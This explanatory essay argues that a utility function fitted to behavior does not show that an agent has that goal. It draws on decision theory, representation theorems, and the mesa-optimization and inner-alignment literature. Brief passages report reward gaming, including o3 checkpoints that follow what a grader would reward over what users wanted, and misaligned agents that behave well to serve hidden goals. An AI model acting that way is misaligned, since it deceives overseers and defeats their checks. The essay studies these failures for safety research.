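# Why a utility function that fits behavior does not show an agent is maximizing it

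## Fitting a utility function and having a goal

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and engineers train robots and language models on similar functions. If a person or machine behaves as though it were maximizing some quantity, it isn't safe to conclude that the quantity is its goal, though people in both fields often do. Almost any behavior maximizes some utility function, since one can always write a function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the system has a goal or, if it does, which one.

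The question matters in practice for artificial intelligence because developers observe a system in some situations and then release it into others. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

### Expected utility, policies and rewards

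Expected utility theory is the usual account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

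$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice under the theory. If the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The best choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which act comes out best. Most decision theorists today read these numbers as a measure of preference, which need not be selfish, so a person who gives away the price of a lavish dinner may also be maximizing expected utility.

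Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and feedback, has its own terms for similar ideas. A policy is a rule that gives the action (or the probabilities of actions) for every situation. A printed table, a few wires and an elaborate planning program can all implement the same policy. A reward function is a utility function that assigns values step by step, to states, actions or transitions between states. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats choosing a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as a case of maximizing expected utility. Often a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the same reward is worth more when it comes sooner.

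### A corridor and three machines

In a toy example, five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 5 has a charger with a lamp above it. A machine starts in any of the other four cells and moves one cell left or right each turn. The run ends when the machine reaches the charger.

Machine A has no sensors and contains a single instruction, to step right. Machine B has a light sensor on each side and steps toward the side with the brighter reading, which brings it toward the lamp. Machine C keeps an up-to-date map of the corridor and stores a target, "reach the charger". At each turn it lists possible sequences of steps, uses the map to work out where each would end, picks the shortest one that ends at the charger, and takes the first step of that sequence.

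Machine B resembles two real light-following robots, Elmer and Elsie. William Grey Walter, a neuroscientist in Bristol, built them in 1948 and 1949, according to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes how the robots moved around near a lighted recharging hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in. Anyone watching would find it natural to say that Elsie wanted to recharge. Elsie contained a phototube, two vacuum-tube amplifiers, and relays for the steering and drive motors.

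In the corridor, machines A, B and C all step right from every cell, so they share one policy and fit the same utility function. Suppose reaching the charger earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns anything, and the discount factor is 0.9. Stepping right all the way is then worth 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1. A machine in cell 3 that steps left once and then heads for the charger gets 0.729 instead of 0.9. A step left from any other cell also delays the reward and lowers its value, so always stepping right is the only optimal policy. Each machine is therefore an as-if maximizer, a system whose behavior matches what maximizing a given utility function would produce, whatever happens inside it. Someone with a complete record of every run from every starting cell could not use it to distinguish the machines or to show that the reward is for reaching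 the charger, because a reward for standing under the lamp or a penalty for every step left would fit the record equally well.

### Three claims that share a vocabulary

"The machine maximizes U" can mean that some utility function describes the machine's behavior. This is true of A, B and C, and we can show it with only a record of their behavior and some algebra.

It can also mean that the description predicts behavior in situations that played no part in fitting it. Here the machines start to differ. As long as the lamp hangs above the charger, "gets to the charger as fast as possible" predicts machine B perfectly, in a corridor of fifty cells or in one with the charger at the left end. It predicts A only where the charger is on the right. Success of this kind always holds over some range of new situations, and it says little about mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes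 room for exactly this use of expected utility in economics, as a theory that may misdescribe the psychology of decisions and still get people's choices right. (Even so, the theory mispredicts people in many real-life choices.)

On the strongest reading, the system contains an internal objective that produces its behavior. Only machine C meets this condition. The predictive claim can hold for machine B over a wide range, but this stronger claim fails because nothing in B registers chargers.

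An internal objective does not guarantee a good fit either. If machine C's map were wrong, C would go to an empty cell, and an observer who scored its steps against the true corridor might conclude that it had no goal. Arghal and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, whose consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. They add that a system with misaligned internal goals may behave as its developers wish because doing so serves those goals. So the fit, whether good or poor, is only weak evidence about whether a system has an internal objective.

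### What counts as an internal objective

As a working definition, an internal objective is a state inside a system that represents an outcome as something to bring about and that the system uses to choose its actions. Machine A's stored instruction does not qualify because it specifies a movement, not an outcome. Machine C's map does not qualify on its own because it represents the charger's position, which would be just as useful to a machine built to avoid chargers. Machine C's stored target represents arrival at the charger as the outcome to bring about. Engraving "reach the charger" on the inside of machine A's case would not give it an internal objective, because nothing in the machine would read the words or use them to choose its steps.

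Machine B comes closer to having a goal, because its sensor readings carry information about where the lamp is and steer its movement. But the readings register a present difference in brightness, and no part of B represents being under the lamp. One can call B's wiring a goal in a very thin sense, provided the word doesn't imply a stored target or any ability to plan.

The most influential terms for this subject come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes what a designer or training process optimized a system for from what the system itself optimizes, if anything. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. This depends on the algorithm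 the system runs, so its inputs and outputs alone don't determine whether it is an optimizer. For example, a person searched among possible designs to find a bottle cap that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

Training is also a search. An algorithm adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on a criterion that Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. If the resulting network runs its own search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion its search uses the mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is the one that a system's behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. Arguably every system has a behavioral objective,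 even a bottle cap, though the bottle cap's may just be to behave like a bottle cap, but only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective. If training had produced the three machines, the same behavioral objective would fit all of them, and only C would have a mesa-objective.

The working definition of an internal objective is wider than the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it does not require search. Suppose a machine stores the charger's cell number as its target, compares it with the number of its current cell, and steps in the direction that reduces the difference. It considers no alternatives, so it is not an optimizer in the 2019 sense, but a represented outcome still steers it. The wider definition seems safer to work with. Hubinger and colleagues say that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, and that the lack of a precise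 definition of "optimizer" makes mesa-optimizers hard to identify in practice.

### The designer's intention and the training reward

People also use "the goal" of an AI system to mean three things that can all differ: what its designers wanted, what the reward function rewarded, and what, if anything, the trained system represents as something to bring about.

A reward function can fail to match its author's intention because the author mixes means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*) argue that human beliefs about how to achieve a goal often distort the reward functions that should express it. Suppose an engineer wants the machine to reach the charger, correctly believes that steps to the right lead there, and so gives a reward of 1 for every step right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy that maximizes this reward never docks. It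 moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4, earning a reward every second step, because reaching the charger would end the run and stop the rewards. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing this gap between the base objective and the programmers' intention the outer alignment problem.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem, and this gap can remain even when the reward is exactly right. In its example, engineers train an agent in mazes where every door is red and give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go reliably to the doors or just as reliably to the red objects. The reward function can't correct this after training, because the finished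 network's outputs no longer depend on it. The field's vocabulary makes this easy to overlook. The opening diagram of *Reinforcement Learning* shows the agent computing rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal, while the survey's definition of a Markov decision process, the standard model of such tasks, has the environment send the reward.

Training in the corridor could likewise yield A, B or C, all with the same reward, though if anything it would favor A. Hubinger and colleagues expect a search procedure to appear where a task is too varied for fixed rules, because search can work out an action for each new case. Search has no such advantage in a game as small as tic-tac-toe, and a single straight corridor is simpler still. Training on thousands of different mazes would make something like C more likely. The researchers present this as a hypothesis supported by a toy model,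 and it concerns what training is likely to produce, not what a particular network contains.

### Where the machines part ways

If the charger is moved to cell 1, the lamp stays over cell 5, and each machine starts in cell 3, then A and B go right, to a cell with no charger, and C goes left. If the lamp is moved along with the charger, B also goes left, and only A goes to the far wall. An observer who had concluded from the original runs that all three machines wanted the charger would correctly predict where one machine goes after the first change and where two go after the second, despite having the same evidence for every prediction.

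Such a change is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or observed and those it now faces. Hubinger and colleagues argue that under distribution shift, a mesa-optimizer's behavior should follow its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because its search computes the behavior directly from the mesa-objective. Whether the internal claim is true therefore affects what kind of failure to expect, as well as how often. Machine A fails by pushing at a wall, while a machine built like C but with the wrong target stored in it would plan a route around obstacles to the wrong place.

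The forecasts can also fail by small amounts. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through grids toward a goal square. One set of grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, and on average about 97 percent of its moves were optimal, so "takes the shortest way to the goal" describes its behavior very well. Yet it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from training, where keys in games usually mean progress, compete with the goal in the prompt. A forecaster who relied on the fitted description would not predict that the model tends to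 stray toward the key.

A situation much like the corridor also arises when developers train language models with a grader, a program or model that scores the answers. A model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes experiments that separated the two goals by changing what models believed the grader would reward. Versions of OpenAI's o3, taken at intermediate points of a training run without safety training, then often did what they believed the grader would reward instead of what users or developers wanted, and this tendency grew as training went on.

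## What representation theorems prove about an agent

The umbrella calculation took utilities of 0, 5 and 10 as given. To explain where such numbers come from, decision theorists usually appeal to a representation theorem, a proof that any preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a utility function, often together with probabilities. These theorems offer close to the best case for inferring a goal from behavior, because they start from a complete and orderly ranking of everything the agent might choose, which is more information than any observer ever has.

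### Utilities from choices

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous of these theorems in 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010). It concerns lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a stated probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern took these probabilities to be objective chances, where other theorists use degrees of belief. Their theorem has four axioms:

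- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. (The usual defense is that someone with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that ends where it began.)
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
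- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

If the axioms hold, there is a utility function U such that, for all lotteries L and M,

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_o P_L(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_M(o)\,U(o)$$

where the sign on the left means "is at least as good as, for this agent". As in the umbrella case, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so aU + b does just as well for any positive a and any b. The theorem adds that no other function does.

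Suppose Ana prefers winning a bicycle to winning a concert ticket, and prefers the ticket to winning nothing. We assign the bicycle a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. We then offer her either the ticket or a chance of winning the bicycle, with nothing if she loses, and adjust that chance until she doesn't mind which she gets. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 0.7, the ticket has a utility of 0.7.

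We can also use that number to predict choices we didn't use to find it. By independence, Ana is indifferent between a half chance of the ticket and a half chance of the 0.7 lottery, which is a 0.35 chance of the bicycle. She would therefore trade a half chance of the ticket for a 0.4 chance of the bicycle. The proof of the theorem replaces each outcome in every lottery with an equally good chance of the best outcome, so that lotteries can be compared by those chances alone. The predictions can be correct even if Ana has never calculated 0.7 or any other number.

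Ana might enjoy the ticket only half as much as the bicycle and dislike taking chances, so we can't conclude that she would enjoy it 70 percent as much. As Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*, the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing this kind of utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can take utilities and probabilities as basic and use them to work out what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive utilities and probabilities from them. A representation theorem does the second. It is then circular to say that Ana chooses the ticket over nothing because it has higher utility, since it has higher utility because she would choose it. The reference article *Decision Theory* adds that expected utility theory is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures,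 not a procedure that agents must follow. An agent need not even have the concept of expected utility.

A defender could reply that the theorem measures something that already exists, as a thermometer does. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a paper on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's early work in this area, argues that decision theorists have seldom separated the problem of measuring belief and desire from the problem of justifying claims about them. The distinction matters here because measuring a quantity presupposes that it exists. The 0.7 measures how much Ana wants the ticket if her ranking came from her desires in the way the theory supposes, but the same procedure would still give 0.7 if she had copied the ranking out of a magazine and stuck to it.

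### Probabilities from choices

Most choices come without stated probabilities. According to Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists speak of choices under risk when the decision-maker knows the probabilities, or sees fit to act as if she did, and otherwise of choices under uncertainty. Savage's theorem, also from 1954, covers choices under uncertainty and derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

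Savage's framework has states, which are ways the world might turn out, and consequences, which are what the agent might get. An act assigns a consequence to every state. "The bicycle if it rains, nothing if it stays dry" is an act, and so is "the ticket either way". Betting preferences carry the information about belief. If Ana would rather stake the bicycle on rain than on a fair coin landing heads, she treats rain as more likely than heads, and finer comparisons narrow the probability down. When her preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that

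$$f \succsim g \iff \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Under the theorem, only one such p exists, and u is again unique up to scale and shift. So an observer who knew all of Ana's preferences would apparently know both what she believes and what she wants.

### When a prize is worth more in one state than another

The probabilities are unique only on the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Put Ana's prizes on a scale where nothing is worth 0, the ticket 7 and the bicycle 10, and suppose Savage's method gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each. A rival account of Ana gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2. It also multiplies the utility of every prize by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it stays dry. The two accounts agree about every act:

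| Act | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, fixed utilities | Probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, utilities that vary with the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle if it rains, nothing if dry | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |
| Ticket either way | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7 | 0.8 × 4.375 + 0.2 × 17.5 = 7 |
| Ticket if it rains, bicycle if dry | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.8 × 4.375 + 0.2 × 25 = 8.5 |

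The multipliers are 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2, so they exactly cancel the change in the probabilities. The same trick works for any probabilities that give rain and dry weather some chance each. If the new probabilities are c, the new utility of a consequence x in state s is

$$v(x,s) = \frac{p(s)}{c(s)}\,u(x)$$

Ana may think that rain and dry weather are equally likely and care about prizes equally in both. Or she may think rain is four times as likely as dry weather but care four times as much about prizes she wins in dry weather. She would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell from them whether she thinks rain is more likely than not.

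Savage's axioms do exclude some ways utility might depend on the state. One axiom requires, roughly, that replacing a worse consequence with a better one never makes an act worse. Ana would violate it if she preferred an umbrella to a sun hat in the rain and the sun hat to the umbrella otherwise. But multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so preferences that satisfy every axiom still fit both accounts of her.

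The rival account can also be natural. Suppose Ana bets on whether a pound will be worth one dollar or four dollars. She values pounds equally in both states, and her bets imply that she considers the states equally likely. An observer who records the prizes in dollars and assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states will instead infer a probability of 0.8 for the one-dollar state and 0.2 for the four-dollar state. The observer can't tell which description is right without knowing what Ana values, which is what the observer hoped to learn.

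In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) points out that dependence on the state is only one neglected source of further representations, and that there are infinitely many more in which something depends on the act. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he reports the usual view that the problem can be solved only if the decision-maker can influence which state comes about. Such influence might help because someone who drives carefully to avoid an accident tells us something about how she values the states themselves. Baccelli argues that the problem can be solved even without such influence, but he has also argued that any complete solution requires preferences that extend beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. If so, evidence about choices alone is not enough for a complete solution.

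### Different beliefs or different notation

The philosopher Lyle Zynda found another kind of rival, which changes the rule for combining belief and value. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes the expected utility framework. In his example, each probability p(E) becomes

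$$b(E) = 9\,p(E) + 1$$

Beliefs now run from 1 for an impossible event to 10 for a certain one, and they don't add up as probabilities do. Ana believes in rain to degree 5.5 and in dry weather to degree 5.5, but in "rain or dry" to degree 10, not 11. Each event contributes the belief in it times the utility of what the act gives there, minus that utility, and the act's value is the sum of these contributions. The bicycle if it rains has a value of 5.5 × 10 − 10 = 45, and the ticket either way has a value of 10 × 7 − 7 = 63. Every act's value is nine times its expected utility, which is 5 for the bicycle and 7 for the ticket, so the ranking never changes. Ana's choices therefore fit a probabilistic expected utility maximizer and someone with other beliefs who maximizes something else equally well.

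Zynda suggested treating as real only what all such representations have in common. Philosophers have generally taken this to leave only the order of a person's beliefs, so Ana can think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this discards differences that show up in how people think. In their example, you choose which of two propositions to stake a prize on. You would hardly need to think if the choice were between 2 + 2 = 4 and George W. Bush being an alien, but you might deliberate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The difference in how far apart the beliefs are seems to explain part of the difference in thinking time.

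Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers realists about belief another reply, using an analogy with length. A rod made of a 2-meter piece and a 3-meter piece is 5 meters long. One could instead record each length as 10 raised to the number of meters, and combine lengths by multiplying rather than adding. Both sets of numbers would describe the same lengths. Similarly, Zynda's numbers may describe Ana's ordinary beliefs in an unusual notation, with the rule for valuing acts changed to match.

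Elliott needs a test for when two descriptions differ only in notation, because otherwise any two that produced the same preferences would qualify. His test requires one translation for beliefs and another for utilities. Each must depend only on the number it translates, and the translated beliefs and utilities must together always yield the original preferences. Zynda's rival passes, but the state-dependent rival fails because the ticket's utility of 7 would have to become 4.375 in one state and 17.5 in the other. An Ana who is fairly sure of rain therefore has a different psychology from one who thinks the chances are even.

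Attitudes to risk are another source of real differences. A person might believe in an event to degree 0.3 but, out of caution, give it a weight of only 0.2 when she chooses. Her bets would match those of someone who believes in it to degree 0.2 and isn't cautious at all. Elliott says that, on the usual reading, these are different psychologies. His account clarifies the realist's claim and answers a good part of Zynda's challenge, but an observer can't use it to determine which of the psychologies an agent has.

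### From a representation to a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg argue that being able to represent an agent as having certain degrees of belief and utilities doesn't show that the agent has them. Similarly, we can represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They call the missing premise Representation Accuracy. It holds that if expected utility maximization with a unique p and u can represent an agent's preferences, then that p and u describe the agent's actual degrees of belief and utilities. No representation theorem proves this. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise argues that nothing in such a theorem shows that the probability function it constructs matches the agent's degrees of belief.

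Meacham and Weisberg use Sherlock Holmes to show how the probabilities and utilities a theorem assigns can differ from an agent's actual beliefs and desires. Holmes begins as an expected utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his behavior, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he keeps acting to protect her. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, and they are now wrong. Philosophers who think that having beliefs and desires is a matter of how best to interpret someone's behavior would probably object that nobody could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an extra assumption about how minds work, which is what they say the theorem needs.

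They then ask what kind of assumption could close the gap. It could be an empirical claim about people, but the evidence is against it. Many of us would drive across town to save 10 dollars on 50 dollars' worth of groceries, but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. People also reliably violate independence in versions of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of a million dollars removed from both options, so independence requires their preference to stay the same.

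Meacham and Weisberg object to rescuing the theory by supposing that the shopper gets a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. If utility includes every impulse, bias and habit, they argue, it is only what remains of preference once belief is taken out, and people trivially maximize it. It also doesn't help to say that the theorem would describe people correctly if their preferences satisfied the axioms. No one has evidence about such people, and their preferences could satisfy the axioms for many reasons. They might use some rule other than expected utility, or have utilities that vary with the state.

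The alternative is to make Representation Accuracy true by definition, so that "utility" just means whatever number the theorem assigns. This is consistent, but then we need some further reason to think that utility in this sense is related to what the agent wants. The theory also can no longer be used to advise an agent. In another of their examples, Jones has a glass of old malt whisky, and drinking it has the highest expected utility for him, but he pours it down the sink. As long as his behavior matches that of some puritanical maximizer, he satisfies the axioms, even though he has acted against his own desires.

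The evidence about shoppers would not apply to a machine that satisfied the axioms perfectly by design, but the Holmes example would. That example requires only that consistent choices can come from something other than the beliefs and utilities in the representation.

### As-if and mentalist readings in economics

Many economists would say they never wanted the stronger claim. In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Savage and the economist Milton Friedman compared a person choosing under risk with an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, judged every angle exactly by eye, and did the calculations almost instantly, though nobody thinks he does this. Friedman and Savage held that we should test such a hypothesis by its predictions.

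On this as-if reading, a fitted utility function can be useful whatever goes on in the agent's head. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that if we say only that someone acts as if she maximizes expected utility, we are just saying that her preferences satisfy the axioms, which we assumed at the start. Prediction may also not be our only aim. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How Not to Do Decision Theory*, say the goals of economic theory are prediction and understanding.

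In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the more radical position that economic theories should be tested only against choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that the first claim does not imply the second. Archaeologists' evidence is mostly pots and ruins, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still hold that the preferences behind them are real mental states.

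Their positive argument for mentalism borrows a principle from the natural sciences. We believe in electrons because our best theories in physics require them. Likewise, our best theories of economic decisions require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, and playing that role is at least a sign of being a mental state. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

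Even if this argument works, it supports only what the best theory requires, and that theory may not be expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think psychologists have already replaced expected utility with better descriptions of human choice, and Dietrich and List themselves say that economics need not explain behavior by the maximization of a single function. In his reply, *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, Christopher Clarke further objects that if we define mental states by their roles, hypotheses about them reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If he is right, the light-following machine and the planning machine in the corridor with the charger would not differ, as long as they responded alike to every input.

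Whether the mechanism matters depends partly on what the model has to predict. Dietrich and List cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who distinguishes models that only get the behavior right from models whose internal processes also match the real ones. Wakker accepts Friedman's defense of the first kind when the aim is to predict a limited range of phenomena fixed in advance. The second kind is better for predicting behavior in situations that no one has foreseen. If the billiard table were slightly tilted, for example, a player who really calculated his shots could correct for the tilt as soon as he knew the angle, whereas a player who relied on practiced skill might miss for a while.

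Dietrich and List also discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a person's choices alone don't show why he makes them. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness or trying to win his host's approval. Or he may have preferences about apples and company together, in which case a ranking does fit once we redescribe his options. All three explanations can fit every choice he makes at the table. Dietrich and List would look for other evidence, such as what he says about his reasons or what he does in situations not yet observed.

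## Why every behavior maximizes some utility function

The dinner guest's choices of apple fit a ranking once we include the company in the description of his options. More generally, if an outcome can include everything that has happened so far, any behavior maximizes some utility function, even behavior that nobody would call purposeful.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a general recipe in 2018. Suppose we know a system's whole policy, so that for every history h (everything the system has observed and done up to now) we know which action it would take next. We then define

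$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The system earns 1 at every step. Nothing can earn more than that per step, so the system maximizes U perfectly.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches. Imagine that someone has connected its motors to a generator that puts out a fixed but patternless stream of numbers. The function U gives 1 to a left twitch at the start, 1 to another left twitch after that, 1 to a right twitch after those two, and so on through the whole stream. If the robot breaks down after eleven minutes, we add that breaking down at exactly that moment is worth 1. (If the numbers are truly random, a function that gives every outcome the same value will do, since every policy then maximizes it.)

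A reader of Shah's post worried that such a robot could still be a threat, because it can't twitch if it breaks and might seize resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a very intelligent machine trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous. But nothing in this robot predicts that its motors could fail or acts to keep them working. The robot contains a number generator and some wires, and the utility function exists only in our description of it.

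The recipe needs a small change for runs that can end. Suppose a run lasts at most ten steps, and the robot's policy is to press its own off switch at the first step, or to twitch at every later step if it is still running. Pressing the switch earns 1 and ends the run. Leaving the switch alone earns 0, but the next nine twitches earn 1 each, so U is higher for a robot that breaks the policy. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction proposed keeping utility at 0 for every step after the first deviation. Pressing the switch then earns 1 and leaving it alone earns 0. Shah replied that he had been assuming runs that never end, where either version works.

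*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses the construction to show that some reward function would make an AI system behave as its user intends. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves well, and reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. As long as H is not empty, every optimal policy stays inside it. Leike and colleagues note that this leaves practical questions open, such as whether a reward model could learn the function from a reasonable amount of data. The proof also doesn't depend on the histories in H being good, so it would just as easily supply a reward function for a set of disastrous histories.

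We can't use the trivial function to predict anything, because we need to know the complete policy before we can write the function down. It is also usually a very long description of a system, which is why some methods of inferring goals penalize complicated functions. But neither point makes it false that the robot maximizes U.

### Outcomes divided too finely

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this because most of them concern lotteries, and Shah's construction starts from a known policy with no probabilities in it. The main remaining requirement is that preferences not be circular. A system's choices between whole histories cannot violate that requirement, because the system never faces exactly the same history twice.

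The philosopher James Dreier had described the underlying difficulty two decades earlier, in *Rational preference* (1996). Suppose someone chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. Her preferences look circular. But Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are available at different times and alongside different alternatives, so we can remove the circle by counting them as two outcomes. Dreier called this fine individuation and warned that it threatens to make the axioms trivial, because no one could show that a person's preferences are circular just by watching what she chose.

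We can't just forbid fine distinctions, because people do make them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to travel back. The traveler ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, since she wanted to spend time in Paris and then go home. Dreier's solution is, roughly, to ask people whether they were drawing such distinctions when they chose. This requires evidence beyond their choices, as Dietrich and List proposed for the dinner guest, and it is hard to see how we could ask a twitching robot the same question.

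The other way to give the axioms content is to decide in advance what may count as an outcome. In the corridor with the charger, for instance, we might allow rewards to depend only on which cell the machine is in. Suppose the machine steps right on its first visit to cell 3 and left on its second. Its prospects from cell 3 are the same on both visits, so a reward of this kind can fit its behavior only if the two directions are equally good. This rules out most rewards. The drawback is that people often care about how something came about as well as where things stand now. A climber may want to have walked up the mountain, but a description of her standing on the summit doesn't include how she got there.

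### Purchases that no ordinary utility function fits

Economists often limit outcomes to the goods a buyer takes home. They usually also assume that more is better, since otherwise a function that gives every bundle the same value would fit any purchase. With those two limits in place, even two shopping trips can refute the claim that someone is maximizing utility. Suppose Ben buys rice and beans by the kilo:

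| Price of rice and of beans | Cost of 1 rice, 2 beans | Cost of 2 rice, 1 beans | What Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 rice, 2 beans |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 rice, 1 beans |

On the first trip, Ben spent 5 when the other bundle cost 4. He could have bought it and used the remaining 1 to get more of both goods. So if he was maximizing a utility function that always rises with more goods, that function must rank 1 unit of rice and 2 of beans strictly above 2 of rice and 1 of beans. By the same reasoning, the second trip requires the opposite ranking, and no function of the goods alone can satisfy both rankings.

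If utility may also depend on prices, a utility function can fit Ben's purchases. For example, he may want to impress his guests by buying two kilos of the more expensive good for every kilo of the cheaper one. With 5 to spend, he would then buy exactly what the table shows. The two trips therefore count against Ben maximizing a utility function that ignores prices, but not against the trivial claim that he maximizes some utility function.

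In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly which shopping records fit a utility function of the ordinary kind. A purchase beats another bundle if that bundle would have cost no more at the time than the buyer spent, and beats it strictly if the bundle would have cost less. A record fails if it contains a circle of purchases, each beating the next, with at least one strict win. Ben's two trips form such a circle. Afriat's theorem says that if a finite record contains no such circle, some continuous utility function that rises in every good makes each purchase the best the buyer could do with the money he spent. The function can also be concave, which means roughly that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of them.

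The proof shows how to build the function. Write x<sub>t</sub> for the bundle bought on trip t and p<sub>t</sub> for the prices. We look for a number U<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> for each trip such that, for every pair of trips s and t,

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\,\big(p_t\cdot x_s - p_t\cdot x_t\big)$$

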